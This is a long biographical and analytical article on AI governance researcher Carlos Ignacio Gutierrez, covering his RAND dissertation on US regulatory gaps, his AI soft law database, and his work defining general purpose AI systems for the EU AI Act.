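# Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez: career and research in AI governance

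## Doctoral training at RAND and the study of gaps in US law (to 2020)

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez is a technology policy researcher who studies how laws and voluntary rules deal with artificial intelligence. He has been a doctoral student at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute based in California; a fellow at Arizona State University's law school; and a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. By mid-2026, he was a product policy lead at Google. His full name in RAND's publications is Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez Gaviria. He is not Carlos M. Gutierrez, the former US Secretary of Commerce.

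His research distinguishes hard law from soft law. Hard law is legislation and regulation that a government can enforce, such as a federal safety standard for cars. Soft law is a program that sets substantive expectations but that a government cannot directly enforce, such as a list of principles, a technical standard or a company's code of conduct. Indirect enforcement is sometimes possible. The Federal Trade Commission may act against a US company for deceiving its customers if it advertises its adherence to a voluntary code and then ignores it, even though no statute obliged it to adopt the code. Hard law binds everyone within its scope, but legislatures and agencies often need years to write it, while a company can adopt a code within weeks and drop it about as quickly.

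Gutierrez first studied hard law. He turned to soft law later, in Arizona, where he built a database of 634 voluntary AI programs. In his doctoral work at RAND, he looked for regulatory gaps, meaning cases in which existing rules do not adequately address a problem that a technology raises. A gap can exist even where there are many rules, if nobody can tell how they apply or if they cover the wrong conduct. Most of his findings depend on this broad definition.

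### Education and work at RAND

Gutierrez took a bachelor's degree in business administration at the University of Notre Dame, majoring in finance and political science, according to RegHorizon's profile, *Dr. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez*. He then took a master's in development administration and planning at University College London on a Chevening scholarship, which the British government awards to students from abroad. On a full doctoral fellowship at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, he earned an MPhil and a PhD in public policy analysis, specialising in technology policy.

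The school, now called the RAND School of Public Policy, is part of a research institute. Its students take courses and write a dissertation while working for pay on RAND's projects for government agencies and other clients. RAND's profile of *Esteban A. Guerrero* lists him as both a PhD candidate and an assistant policy researcher, and the Migration Policy Institute's page on *Alejandra Lopez* lists the same two roles under the school's older name. Students trained this way learn to write for officials who have a decision to make, and Gutierrez's dissertation is partly written that way, since it sorts problems by the kind of fix they need.

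Gutierrez co-wrote at least one RAND report during these years. *Face Recognition Technologies* (Yeung, Balebako and colleagues, 2020) describes the privacy and bias problems of systems that recognise people on camera. Gutierrez was the third of four authors, who wrote it for the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a research centre that RAND operates for the US Department of Homeland Security. The report came out in May 2020, four months after his dissertation, whose second case study is also about face recognition.

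### How the dissertation found its gaps

Gutierrez submitted *The Unforeseen Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Society* in January 2020, and RAND published it as dissertation RGSDA319-1. His committee members were Dave Baiocchi, Nidhi Kalra, John Seely Brown and William Welser IV. Kalra had written extensively on policy for self-driving cars, and Brown had directed Xerox's Palo Alto research centre.

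In his dissertation, Gutierrez asks which regulatory gaps AI methods and applications create in the United States, and what patterns across those gaps could help people plan. Here, a method is a technique such as machine learning, and an application is a use of that technique, such as driving a car.

To answer them, Gutierrez conducted a systematic review, in which a researcher searches for, screens and analyses publications by a protocol fixed in advance. The method comes largely from medicine, where it keeps reviewers from picking the trials that suit them. It is less common in legal scholarship, where authors usually choose the cases and articles that bear on their argument. His search of academic databases returned 5,240 candidate articles. Screening reduced these to 241, published between 1976 and February 2018. From these he extracted 50 distinct gaps.

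Gutierrez counted gaps that scholars had described in print rather than searching the US Code for defects himself, so the count omits any problem that no academic had yet written about. Because the study covers a long period, the count may also include gaps that closed long before 2020, such as some described in the 1980s.

### Four ways for a rule to fail

Gutierrez based his classification on that of Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar who studies how law responds to technological change. Her scheme has four types, which he labels novelty, targeting, uncertainty and obsolescence. American law on self-driving cars illustrates each type, though he might classify some of these cases differently.

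*Novelty* means that a technology creates a situation for which no suitable rule exists and a new one is needed. Nevada wrote such a rule in 2011, when it became the first state to pass a law authorising self-driving cars on its roads.

*Uncertainty* means that a rule exists but its application to the new case is unclear. Many vehicle standards refer to a "driver", for example, but it is unclear who or what the driver is in a car without a human at the wheel. In February 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that sets those standards, told Google that it would treat the software as the driver for the design Google had described. The agency did this by interpreting the existing standards, without amending them.

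*Targeting* means that a rule covers too much or too little once the technology arrives. In the same letter, the agency considered a standard that requires a foot-operated brake. Software has no foot, even if it counts as the driver, so the agency concluded that interpretation could not solve the problem and that Google would need an exemption or a change to the standard.

*Obsolescence* means that a rule has lost its purpose. For example, New York long required drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel while the car was moving, a rule that protects nobody in a car that steers itself.

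These types describe only what has gone wrong with a rule. To classify gaps by subject, Gutierrez adapted themes from a 2017 map of AI policy by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo's main headings were justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of labour. Calo meant them as an agenda for policymakers. Gutierrez used them as categories, so that he could sort each gap by both legal defect and policy area.

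The dissertation reports the results by type as percentages. With only 50 gaps, the counts are easier to judge.

| Type of gap | What is wrong | Share | Gaps out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A rule exists, but its application is unclear | 42% | 21 |
| Targeting | A rule covers too much or too little | 26% | 13 |
| Obsolescence | A rule has lost its purpose | 20% (the remainder) | 10 |
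| Novelty | No suitable rule exists | 12% | 6 |

The obsolescence row is what the other three leave over, on the assumption that each gap has exactly one type.

Gutierrez concluded from the whole set that most gaps do not need new regulation or a new governance framework. He also concluded that the gaps lie mainly at the federal and state levels of government, and that scholars attribute them to applications of AI more often than to AI methods.

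### Two cases in detail

The dissertation also contains two case studies, the first on self-driving cars and urban sprawl. The usual argument is that people who can work or sleep on the way to the office mind a long commute less, so they may move farther out, where land is cheap. If enough households do so, cities spread, and traffic and the cost of public services rise. The case suits a study of gaps because the bodies that regulate cars have little say over sprawl. Federal agencies set vehicle standards and states license drivers, while zoning is mostly a local matter.

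The second case, on facial recognition, has the same subject as the RAND report. Yeung and colleagues sorted systems by whether the person consents to the image and by the type of comparison. A system may match one face with one stored picture to verify an identity, or check one or more faces against many pictures to find out who someone is. They rated passport control at a border, with consent and a single comparison, as the most accurate kind of system and the least risky for privacy. Picking faces out of an airport crowd was rated worst on both measures. They placed visa screening, with medium accuracy and low privacy risk, and the identification of detainees, with medium accuracy and high privacy risk, in between. They describe every system as a trade-off between accuracy and privacy, although at the two extremes of their own scheme higher accuracy comes with lower privacy risk.

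They also listed warning signs for officials considering such a system: unexpected secondary uses of personal data, images captured without consent, no accessible way to correct a false match, poor training data, and human interpretation of the results, which can add its own bias. They found no unified set of legal rules. Multiple statutes and regulations created a disjointed policy environment, which limited how far anyone could address the privacy and bias concerns. They presented the project as exploratory, not as a full account of the technology.

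That finding is somewhat at odds with the dissertation's main conclusion. Where many partial rules overlap, each defect may look fixable by adjusting an existing rule, while the problem is that nothing ties the rules together. Some American cities made new rules instead. San Francisco, for example, barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019.

### Do most gaps need only old rules?

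The count of gaps supports Gutierrez's conclusion, since only 6 of the 50 are of the novelty type. In the other 44, a rule already exists and needs to be clarified, redrawn or removed. On these figures, a legislature that passed a new statute for every new AI product would usually duplicate existing law.

However, "no new regulation" does not mean that lawmakers have little to do. Uncertainty, which accounts for 21 of the 50 gaps, is the only type that a court or an agency can often settle by interpretation alone, as the highway agency did with the word "driver". Targeting (13 gaps) and obsolescence (10) usually require someone to amend or repeal a text. Together with the 6 cases of novelty, they make up 29 gaps, or 58%, that probably call for some formal change in the rules. This figure is rough, because agencies can sometimes grant exemptions and some uncertainties persist until a legislature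 steps in.

The classification also biases the result toward the three of its four types that presuppose an existing rule, because American law is so large that a patient reader can nearly always find a rule that touches a problem. General doctrines such as negligence cover almost any harm. Whether a situation counts as new, or as an old one with an unclear answer, is therefore partly the choice of the person coding it.

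Gutierrez did the coding for this study alone, which he acknowledges as a limitation. Reviewers normally have two people code the same material and report how often they agree, but a study with one coder can't report this. The categories leave room for disagreement. For example, New York's one-hand rule could equally be classed as a targeting problem, because it still makes sense for ordinary cars.

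The low share of novelty gaps is fairly reliable, but the exact order of the types is less so. For novelty to reach a majority, 20 of the other 44 gaps would have to move into it, far more than ordinary slips would produce. That would take a systematic error, such as a habit of writing "unclear rule" where a colleague would write "no rule", and nearly all 21 uncertainty gaps would have to be misclassified this way. By contrast, moving only four gaps from uncertainty to targeting would tie those two types at 17 each, and moving two from obsolescence to novelty would tie the bottom two at 8 each.

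This kind of count also gives every gap the same weight, so an outdated rule about steering wheels adds as much to the total as a missing rule about a lethal hazard. If the six novelty gaps happened to be the most serious, a policymaker would have good reason to start with them, but the percentages would not show this.

The date of the literature is the more serious limit. The search ended in February 2018, and OpenAI released the first of its GPT language models that June. Gutierrez acknowledged the cut-off, but he could not have known how much would follow it. Most AI systems in the period he sampled did one job, so it was natural for scholars to trace gaps to applications. That approach suits language models poorly, because the same model can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions.

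Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that policymakers were increasingly looking to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications, and examined what law could do about the broader risks. Their argument suggests that the balance between methods and applications in Gutierrez's sample reflected AI before 2018 and should not be assumed to hold for later years without a new search, though it does not show that he miscounted.

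Not all the problems raised by language models count against Gutierrez's position. Whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted books, for example, is a question about how existing copyright law applies, so it is a clear case of uncertainty. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, reviewed many concerns about AI, including copyright, the use of people's likenesses, fraud and cyberattacks. It concluded that some needed an immediate regulatory response but many did not. This conclusion is close to Gutierrez's and covers problems that the literature he reviewed could not. It is weaker as confirmation, since ITIF was judging policy and did not code a sample by a protocol.

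The harder cases are those where it is difficult to identify an existing rule to adapt. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, list cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. Criminal law already covers the first two, but there is hardly any law to amend for the third. The three RAND researchers asked 24 US experts about possible remedies because the effect of the available legal measures remained uncertain. California's legislature had already addressed part of this area with a new statute in 2025, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

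Adapting old rules can also take too long. Courts and agencies clarify them case by case, which works when the technology changes slowly enough for their answers to be useful. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), also at RAND, judged that technical progress was outpacing policy and regulation, and that governments alone were unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. They looked to business and civil society to do some of what governments leave undone.

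## The soft law fellowship at Arizona State University (2020 to 2022)

After RAND, Gutierrez moved from studying gaps in binding law to studying the voluntary rules that often fill them. He became the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fellow at the Center for Law, Science and Innovation, part of Arizona State University's Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law. Gary Marchant, a law professor and the centre's faculty director, became his main co-author.

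The fellowship probably began around the start of 2020. Shortly before July 2021, the Center for Law, Science and Innovation announced that the two men had spent a year and a half on their database of AI soft law. Gutierrez still held the title in December 2021, and by July 2022 he was at the Future of Life Institute.

The Charles Koch Foundation funded the project with a $460,000 grant that ran from September 2019 to June 2022, according to Arizona State University's *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence*. Charles Koch, an American industrialist, has long funded campaigns for smaller government, and ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) presented the project as a study of alternatives to regulation, which "can hinder innovation and quickly become outdated". Gutierrez and Marchant defended soft law, but they also reported a finding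 unfavorable to self-regulation: about two-thirds of the programs they found disclosed no way of putting their promises into practice.

Gutierrez helped to write soft law as well as study it. RegHorizon lists him as vice-chair of a policy committee on AI and autonomous systems at the IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes technical standards. He also belonged to the IEEE working group, chaired by Marchant, for P2863, a recommended practice for how organisations should govern their use of AI.

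### Why study voluntary rules?

The case for soft law starts from what Marchant calls the pacing problem, which is that technology usually changes faster than governments can regulate it. In an interview with both men, the Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Marchant recalled a private meeting on nanotechnology with US federal agencies about 15 years earlier. The agencies all expected to rely on soft law at first, because regulations would need agreed definitions and measurement methods that might take ten years to develop. Marchant wrote in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology.

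Besides speed, Marchant and Gutierrez argued that soft law has the advantages of flexibility and international reach. Any organisation can start a program and amend it when conditions change. A company can also follow the same technical standard in every country where it operates, while a statute usually applies only within one country. Gutierrez gave the example of self-driving cars, for which some 14 or 15 countries had published guidelines on what developers should report and how they should test, but did not yet have national regulations prescribing exactly what to do.

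Soft law doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow the rules, so the project began by studying its use in older technologies. Scholars wrote case studies of soft law in nanotechnology, the life sciences, environmental technology, and information and communication technology for a special issue of *Jurimetrics*, a law and technology journal. Gutierrez, Marchant and Lucille Tournas, a colleague at the law school, drew the case studies together in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (2020).

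Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council that successful programs had relied on one of three incentives. Sometimes a government issues soft law as a warning, and organisations comply because they expect hard law to follow. Sometimes an industry writes its own rules to avoid hard law, as American video game publishers did in 1994 when they set up a ratings board because Congress was threatening to impose labelling rules. In other cases, organisations comply because they benefit, such as by improving their reputation or gaining a defence in court. Marchant called the historical record mixed, with some successes and many failures.

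### Building the database

The second phase of the project was a survey of soft law for AI as it then stood. Gutierrez and Marchant used a scoping review, a method for mapping what exists on a subject. A program had to pass three tests to enter the database:

1. It met the definition of soft law.
2. It dealt with the governance or management of AI methods or applications.
3. Its makers had published it by 31 December 2019.

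The search produced 634 programs. The team described each one with 14 variables, such as its origin, year and type, and labelled its text using a set of 15 themes and 78 sub-themes. For example, the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were recorded as a 2019 program by an international body of governments, written to influence others. The team found 10 of the themes and 18 of the sub-themes in their text.

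Marchant credited Gutierrez with "the major lifting". The grant also paid law students to gather and analyse data. The team worked mainly in English and used Google Translate for programs they found in other languages, so they probably missed many that circulated only locally. Gutierrez guessed in mid-2021 that another 200 programs might have appeared since the cut-off.

In *Soft law 2.0*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site, he and Marchant divided the programs by type.

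| Type of program | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
| Standards | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification or voluntary program | 16 | 2.5% |
| Voluntary moratorium or ban | 12 | 1.9% |

Organisations had produced about 90% of the programs between 2017 and 2019, though the earliest dated from 2001, according to *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the Brookings article in which the two men launched the database. Education and the displacement of labour was the theme with the most labelled passages (815), and 43% of programs mentioned transparency in general terms.

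Governments created 36% of the programs, more than any other group. This surprised both men, because people often equate soft law with industry self-regulation. Alliances of government, companies and non-profits created another 21%. About 54% of the programs came from the United States, Europe or international organisations, and very few came from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia.

Gutierrez emphasized a difference between the United States and Europe. In the United States, governments had produced about 24% of the programs and companies about 23%. In Europe, governments acting alone had produced 51%, and companies alone only 1.4%. He attributed this to Europe's more precautionary approach to technology. He may be right, but the comparison supports his explanation less than it seems to. The European percentages fit a total of 70 programs, with exactly one from a company. Those numbers are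 implausibly low for a whole continent, and the Brookings article lists the United Kingdom separately from Europe. The European row therefore probably covers only programs that spanned Europe, which EU institutions would likely dominate whether or not they were precautionary.

The team also recorded whom each program was meant to influence. They found that 82% were meant to guide outsiders as well as the programs' creators, while the other 18% were meant only for internal use. Gutierrez and Marchant put Google's AI principles and Deutsche Telekom's guidelines in the second group. They saw Google's principles as norms for its employees that also showed the public what to expect from the company.

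### Levers and roles

Gutierrez and Marchant found that only about 30% of programs publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Gutierrez defines an enforcement mechanism as any arrangement by which an organisation puts a voluntary program into practice, so a staff training course and an outside audit count equally. He acknowledged that the figure is a minimum, because some organisations may have had unpublished mechanisms. The figure also covers every type of program, and more than half of the database consists of recommendations and strategies, many of which advise other people and leave their authors with little to enforce. The share among documents that contain promises would be better evidence of how often those promises are broken or empty.

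He sorted the mechanisms by whose resources they used and by whether they were levers or roles. Internal mechanisms draw on the organisation's own resources, while external ones bring in independent third parties. Levers are actions an organisation can take, and roles are the people it puts in charge of them. Gutierrez surveyed the options in his own article, *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (2021).

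An example from after the database's cut-off helps explain the grouping. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke them down into 30 specific actions, several of which match Gutierrez's categories. In the table below, red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

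| Category | Mechanisms in the database | Match in the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Internal lever | Training, procedures, commitments, indicators, a budget | Internal red-teaming; a program to detect insider threats |
| Internal role | Champions, units, committees, support from top executives | Trust and safety teams |
| External lever | Third-party verification; influence over suppliers and partners | Red-teaming by outsiders; bounties for reporting flaws |
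| External role | Committees of outsiders | None |

The cell is empty because, although the companies agreed to let outsiders test their products, nobody outside had the job of checking whether they kept the commitments as a whole. Wang and colleagues identified this lack of monitoring as a central flaw in the design.

Levers and roles are less distinct than they appear in the table. The OECD article lists committees as roles, whereas the Brookings article gives them as an example of levers. This overlap would matter less to an organisation designing a program than to anyone counting how often each kind of mechanism occurs. The grouping also did not measure whether a mechanism worked, and Marchant said that the mechanisms were not all equally effective.

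### Ethics washing and Soft Law 2.0

Critics call it ethics washing when a company publishes principles to look responsible and then doesn't act on them. The practice can also mislead lawmakers into believing that someone is already dealing with the problem. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who worked with the Carnegie Council, asked in the interview whether companies could use the illusion of soft law to block effective regulation. Marchant said they could, and that this had happened with earlier technologies and was happening with AI.

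Soft law's flexibility makes the objection stronger. In its 2018 principles, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025 and didn't need anyone else's consent.

Gutierrez and Marchant's answer was "Soft Law 2.0", which they set out in the OECD article and later at greater length in a law journal article, *Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023). They proposed that a program's designers decide at the outset why anyone would comply and how they would show it. The designers should start with the incentive, because an organisation with no reason to comply won't spend money on training or audits, and then choose levers and roles that suit it.

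Some of the best incentives in their examples come from third parties that control something an organisation needs. Leading journals will publish stem cell research only if the scientists follow agreed guidelines, which are soft law. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard. Marchant said insurers had changed how firms handled nanotechnology while regulators were still settling definitions.

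The two men developed these ideas further in a double special issue of two IEEE publications in December 2021, which they edited with Katina Michael, a professor at Arizona State who studies technology and society. In their introduction, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) urged organisations not to spend resources on programs they did not intend to implement. Articles in the issue examined insurance, certification, review boards and professional societies as ways to ensure that programs are carried out. Two contributors from the Charles Koch Institute, which had ties to the funder, proposed hard law for government use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial use. The issue also included "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law" by Ryan Calo, whose policy map had supplied the themes for Gutierrez's dissertation (Technology and Society, *Access Volume 2, Issue 4, 2021*,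 2021).

Government purchasing is another possible incentive, and Gutierrez returned to the database to study it. His essay *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* appeared in The Regulatory Review in July 2022. He found 86 statements about purchasing in 44 programs, about 7% of those in the database. Governments, alone or with partners, had made 88% of the statements. Of the 86, 72% were guidance for the issuing body or others within its sphere of influence, and 66% suggested better purchasing procedures. British guidance written with the World Economic Forum, for example, told agencies to keep testing an AI tool throughout its life and to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. Only 27% of the statements mentioned protecting rights.

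Gutierrez argued that governments, as large customers, could reward responsible AI. A purchasing agency can make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. The essay shows how governments talked about procurement up to 2019, but gives no evidence on whether suppliers behaved differently as a result.

Soft Law 2.0 is a sensible answer to the charge that principles alone are empty, but it is less convincing where compliance is expensive. Marchant himself named this as a special difficulty with AI, because companies may have to forgo profitable uses, such as tools that manipulate people, and concern for their reputation may not be enough to persuade them. The threat of hard law could be enough, and two of the three incentives that Gutierrez drew from history depend on it. But the argument for soft law starts from the pacing problem, and if legislatures are as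 slow as that implies, companies have less reason to fear them. Soft law will then tend to be weakest where it is most needed. Insurers, journals and public buyers can apply some of the missing pressure, but only to companies that depend on them.

### Have AI companies kept their promises?

Large AI companies have made many voluntary commitments since Gutierrez left Arizona, and researchers have begun to check them. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, giving one point for each of 30 actions a company had publicly documented by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which joined only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this measure, and 11 scored zero.

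These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that protected its model weights well but said nothing about it would get no points, and companies can have good reason to keep security measures private. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything, since a company may have planned the same work anyway. The results still support Gutierrez's view that a program should require evidence of compliance from the start. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a company that disclosed nothing kept its promise.

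Twelve developers of advanced AI have published safety frameworks, which state how they will test their models for catastrophic risks and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 instances of commitments through 12 pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. The figure fell to 30% under a looser standard that accepted a mention of the general kind of commitment. The companies gave no clear notice for 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

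An AI model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the material independently, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. A company that weakened its text did not necessarily break a promise, since it may have learned that an earlier test was useless. Gutierrez and Marchant valued soft law partly because organisations could make such corrections quickly. But if companies had mainly been correcting mistakes, more of the changes would probably have strengthened the texts.

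The most serious promises were companies' pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges as well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to discount the grades it gives companies. The changes to the pledges are easier to check because the companies publish the texts.

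Lawmakers have since given some of these documents legal force, which is the path from soft to hard law that Marchant had described. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explained that under California's 2025 statute, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The developer still writes the framework, and it can weaken a commitment before breaking it if it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days.

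## Defining general purpose AI at the Future of Life Institute (2022 to 2023)

Gutierrez joined the Future of Life Institute around the start of 2022, and on 25 January he signed a letter on its behalf as AI Policy Researcher. He came from a Koch-funded study of alternatives to regulation, whereas the institute lobbies for binding law. In *Our Position on AI* (2024), the institute describes its mission as steering transformative technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks".

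He also took on roles outside the institute. The *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* announced that he had just become co-chair of the AI policy committee of IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineers' association. His profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez*, lists him as a civil society member of two OECD expert groups, one on AI incidents and the other on AI risk and accountability.

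### Advice on a voluntary American framework

The Future of Life Institute (2022) sent the letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards. The institute was responding to an early outline of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. Gutierrez signed the letter with Anthony Aguirre, Jared Brown and Richard Mallah, and was the contact for questions. The views were the institute's, so it is hard to tell which of them began with him.

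The four expected that organisations would use the framework mainly for AI with a narrow job, but urged NIST to cover general purpose systems throughout it as well. They also asked NIST to write "domain" and "use" in the plural, because the singular could imply that an AI system has only one intended purpose. Gutierrez soon took up the same problem in his main work on European law. In the letter, they also proposed that NIST call some applications and development practices unacceptable, however well a company managed their risks. The institute's concerns included AI-powered hacking tools and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself.

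In comments on the framework's first draft, again with Gutierrez as contact, the Future of Life Institute described the framework as a "soft law alternative" for organisations that develop or deploy AI. The institute also asked for guidance on how a system should recognise the limits of its knowledge. The developer of a narrow system can list many of the cases it was not designed for, but this is much harder for a system with hundreds of possible uses.

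NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023) argued that organisations would need incentives to apply the framework. It suggested that AI conferences could require authors to comply with it, insurers could offer better cover to firms that used it, and governments could favour compliant suppliers. When Gutierrez was in Arizona, he and Marchant proposed similar roles for insurers and public buyers, so he probably had a large part in this statement.

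### A law organised by intended purpose

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and low. A system's level depended heavily on its intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants, for example, was high risk. This approach works when the developer has a use in mind, but it works badly for a system such as GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could help to screen applicants or write a poem, although OpenAI had not built it specifically for either.

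The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) warned that if the Act left out general purpose systems, the whole burden of compliance would fall on the businesses that built products on them. A small company might be unable to find or correct a flaw in a model that someone else had trained. The brief, which lists Risto Uuk as the contact, proposed duties for the original developers, including an assessment by an outside body before release. According to the *FLI October 2022 Newsletter*, the institute and nine other civil society organisations then asked the European Parliament to impose obligations on these developers in advance.

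Any such duty needed a definition of the systems it covered. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had drafted one that covered systems performing "generally applicable functions", such as image and speech recognition, pattern detection and translation. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) warned that this might even include linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a line to data. That reading is a stretch, because a regulator would first have to accept the fitted line as an AI system. Image recognition is a better example of how the definition was too broad, since the Council named it and many image recognisers do only one job.

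Participants in a roundtable that included Aguirre generally agreed that the definition was too broad and vague, according to *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the discussion. Yet the institute's May 2022 brief had kept the phrase "generally applicable functions", adding only that a system must be able to have multiple intended and unintended purposes. Gutierrez and his co-authors dropped the phrase five months later.

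Uuk and colleagues also cited a survey of EU start-ups by Andreas Liebl and Till Klein, in which 45% said their systems were general purpose under the draft definition and 13% were unsure. The unsure responses are direct evidence of confusion, but the 45% figure is harder to interpret. Some of these companies may really have been building on general models, and the survey does not separate them from companies that met the definition only because its wording was loose.

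### Four kinds of generality

*A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) set out the institute's alternative in four pages in October 2022. Gutierrez and his colleagues later published a revised version in a journal. He wrote the proposal with Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who was then the institute's head of policy and strategy; Uuk, who worked on EU policy at the institute; Claire Boine, a legal researcher who had been a senior research fellow there; and Matija Franklin, who was in the experimental psychology department at University College London.

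Gutierrez and his colleagues found little agreement in earlier literature on what "general purpose AI system" (GPAIS) meant. Few authors had used the term before the EU took it up, and those who had applied it to anything from a machine with human-level abilities to a medical simulation that could predict the results of treatment for different diseases.

The paper separates four dimensions in which a system can be general. An image classifier, which assigns pictures to categories, scores differently on them.

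| Dimension | What a more general system has | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | More broad kinds of skill, such as language and vision | Narrow |
| Domain | Uses in more sectors, such as health care and education | Possibly general |
| Task | More specific, separable jobs, such as summarising a text | Narrow |
| Output | More varied results, such as essays, images or game moves | Probably narrow |

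Generality is also distinct from capability, which is how well a system does something. Generality is how broadly and evenly that competence extends. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was highly capable but very narrow. A system could also be very general but mediocre at everything it does.

Gutierrez and his co-authors based their definition on tasks. A distinct task, such as summarising a text or answering a class of questions, is specific enough to test, unlike a broad ability such as "processing text". Tasks also allow comparisons between systems with very different outputs. The Council's word, "function", had no settled meaning. The draft Act used it 12 times, sometimes for a system's objective and sometimes for a person's role.

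### The definition applied to three systems

Gutierrez and his co-authors defined a general purpose AI system (GPAIS) as any AI system that "can accomplish or be adapted to accomplish a range of distinct tasks ...". A fixed-purpose system can do only the tasks its developers trained it to do, whereas the developers of a GPAIS can train it first and choose tasks afterwards.

GPT-3 meets the definition because OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a text, and developers then adapted it to translate and write computer code. An image classifier does not meet it, even if hospitals, farms and car makers all use it, because it performs the same task in each place.

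A voice assistant comes closer to being general purpose, but Gutierrez and his co-authors would exclude it if each task, such as recognising speech, setting alarms or looking up the weather, has its own specially trained model and the assistant can do nothing else. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2022), a short version that Gutierrez wrote with Uuk and Aguirre for the OECD site, explains the two kinds of generality behind this exclusion. A company can bundle many fixed-purpose systems, or a single system can do tasks for which nobody specifically trained it. A regulator can list the purposes of a bundle and assess each one, but this is much harder for a single system when even its developer doesn't know everything it can do.

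The definition is clearer than the Council's, but it leaves two of its terms open. One is "distinct task". The institute's May brief had described spotting skin cancer and spotting potholes as two quite different purposes. If they are also distinct tasks, an image classifier retrained from one to the other might qualify as a GPAIS. Excluding image classifiers makes sense only if labelling pictures counts as one task whatever the pictures contain, and the definition does not settle whether it does.

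The other is "adapted". The OECD article lists MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, as general purpose. DeepMind trained a separate MuZero network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go. MuZero is therefore general purpose only if adapting a system includes retraining it from scratch. But then linear regression would also qualify, since anyone can fit a new line to new data. The definition probably needs a limit on how much retraining counts as adaptation.

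The proposal also did not resolve the Act's main difficulty. A regulator can use a definition to identify systems that lack an intended purpose, but not to determine how risky they are. Boine and David Rolnick took up the wider question in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023). They traced the idea of intended purpose through EU law and compared regulating these systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

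### Four approaches to distinct tasks

Gutierrez returned to the first of these open terms in June 2023, with Uuk and Alex Tamkin of Stanford University. They compared four approaches to deciding whether a system's range of distinct tasks makes it a GPAIS: quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence. They wanted a method that companies could apply without much uncertainty or expense, that could cover language, vision, speech and robotics, and that would still work as the technology advanced.

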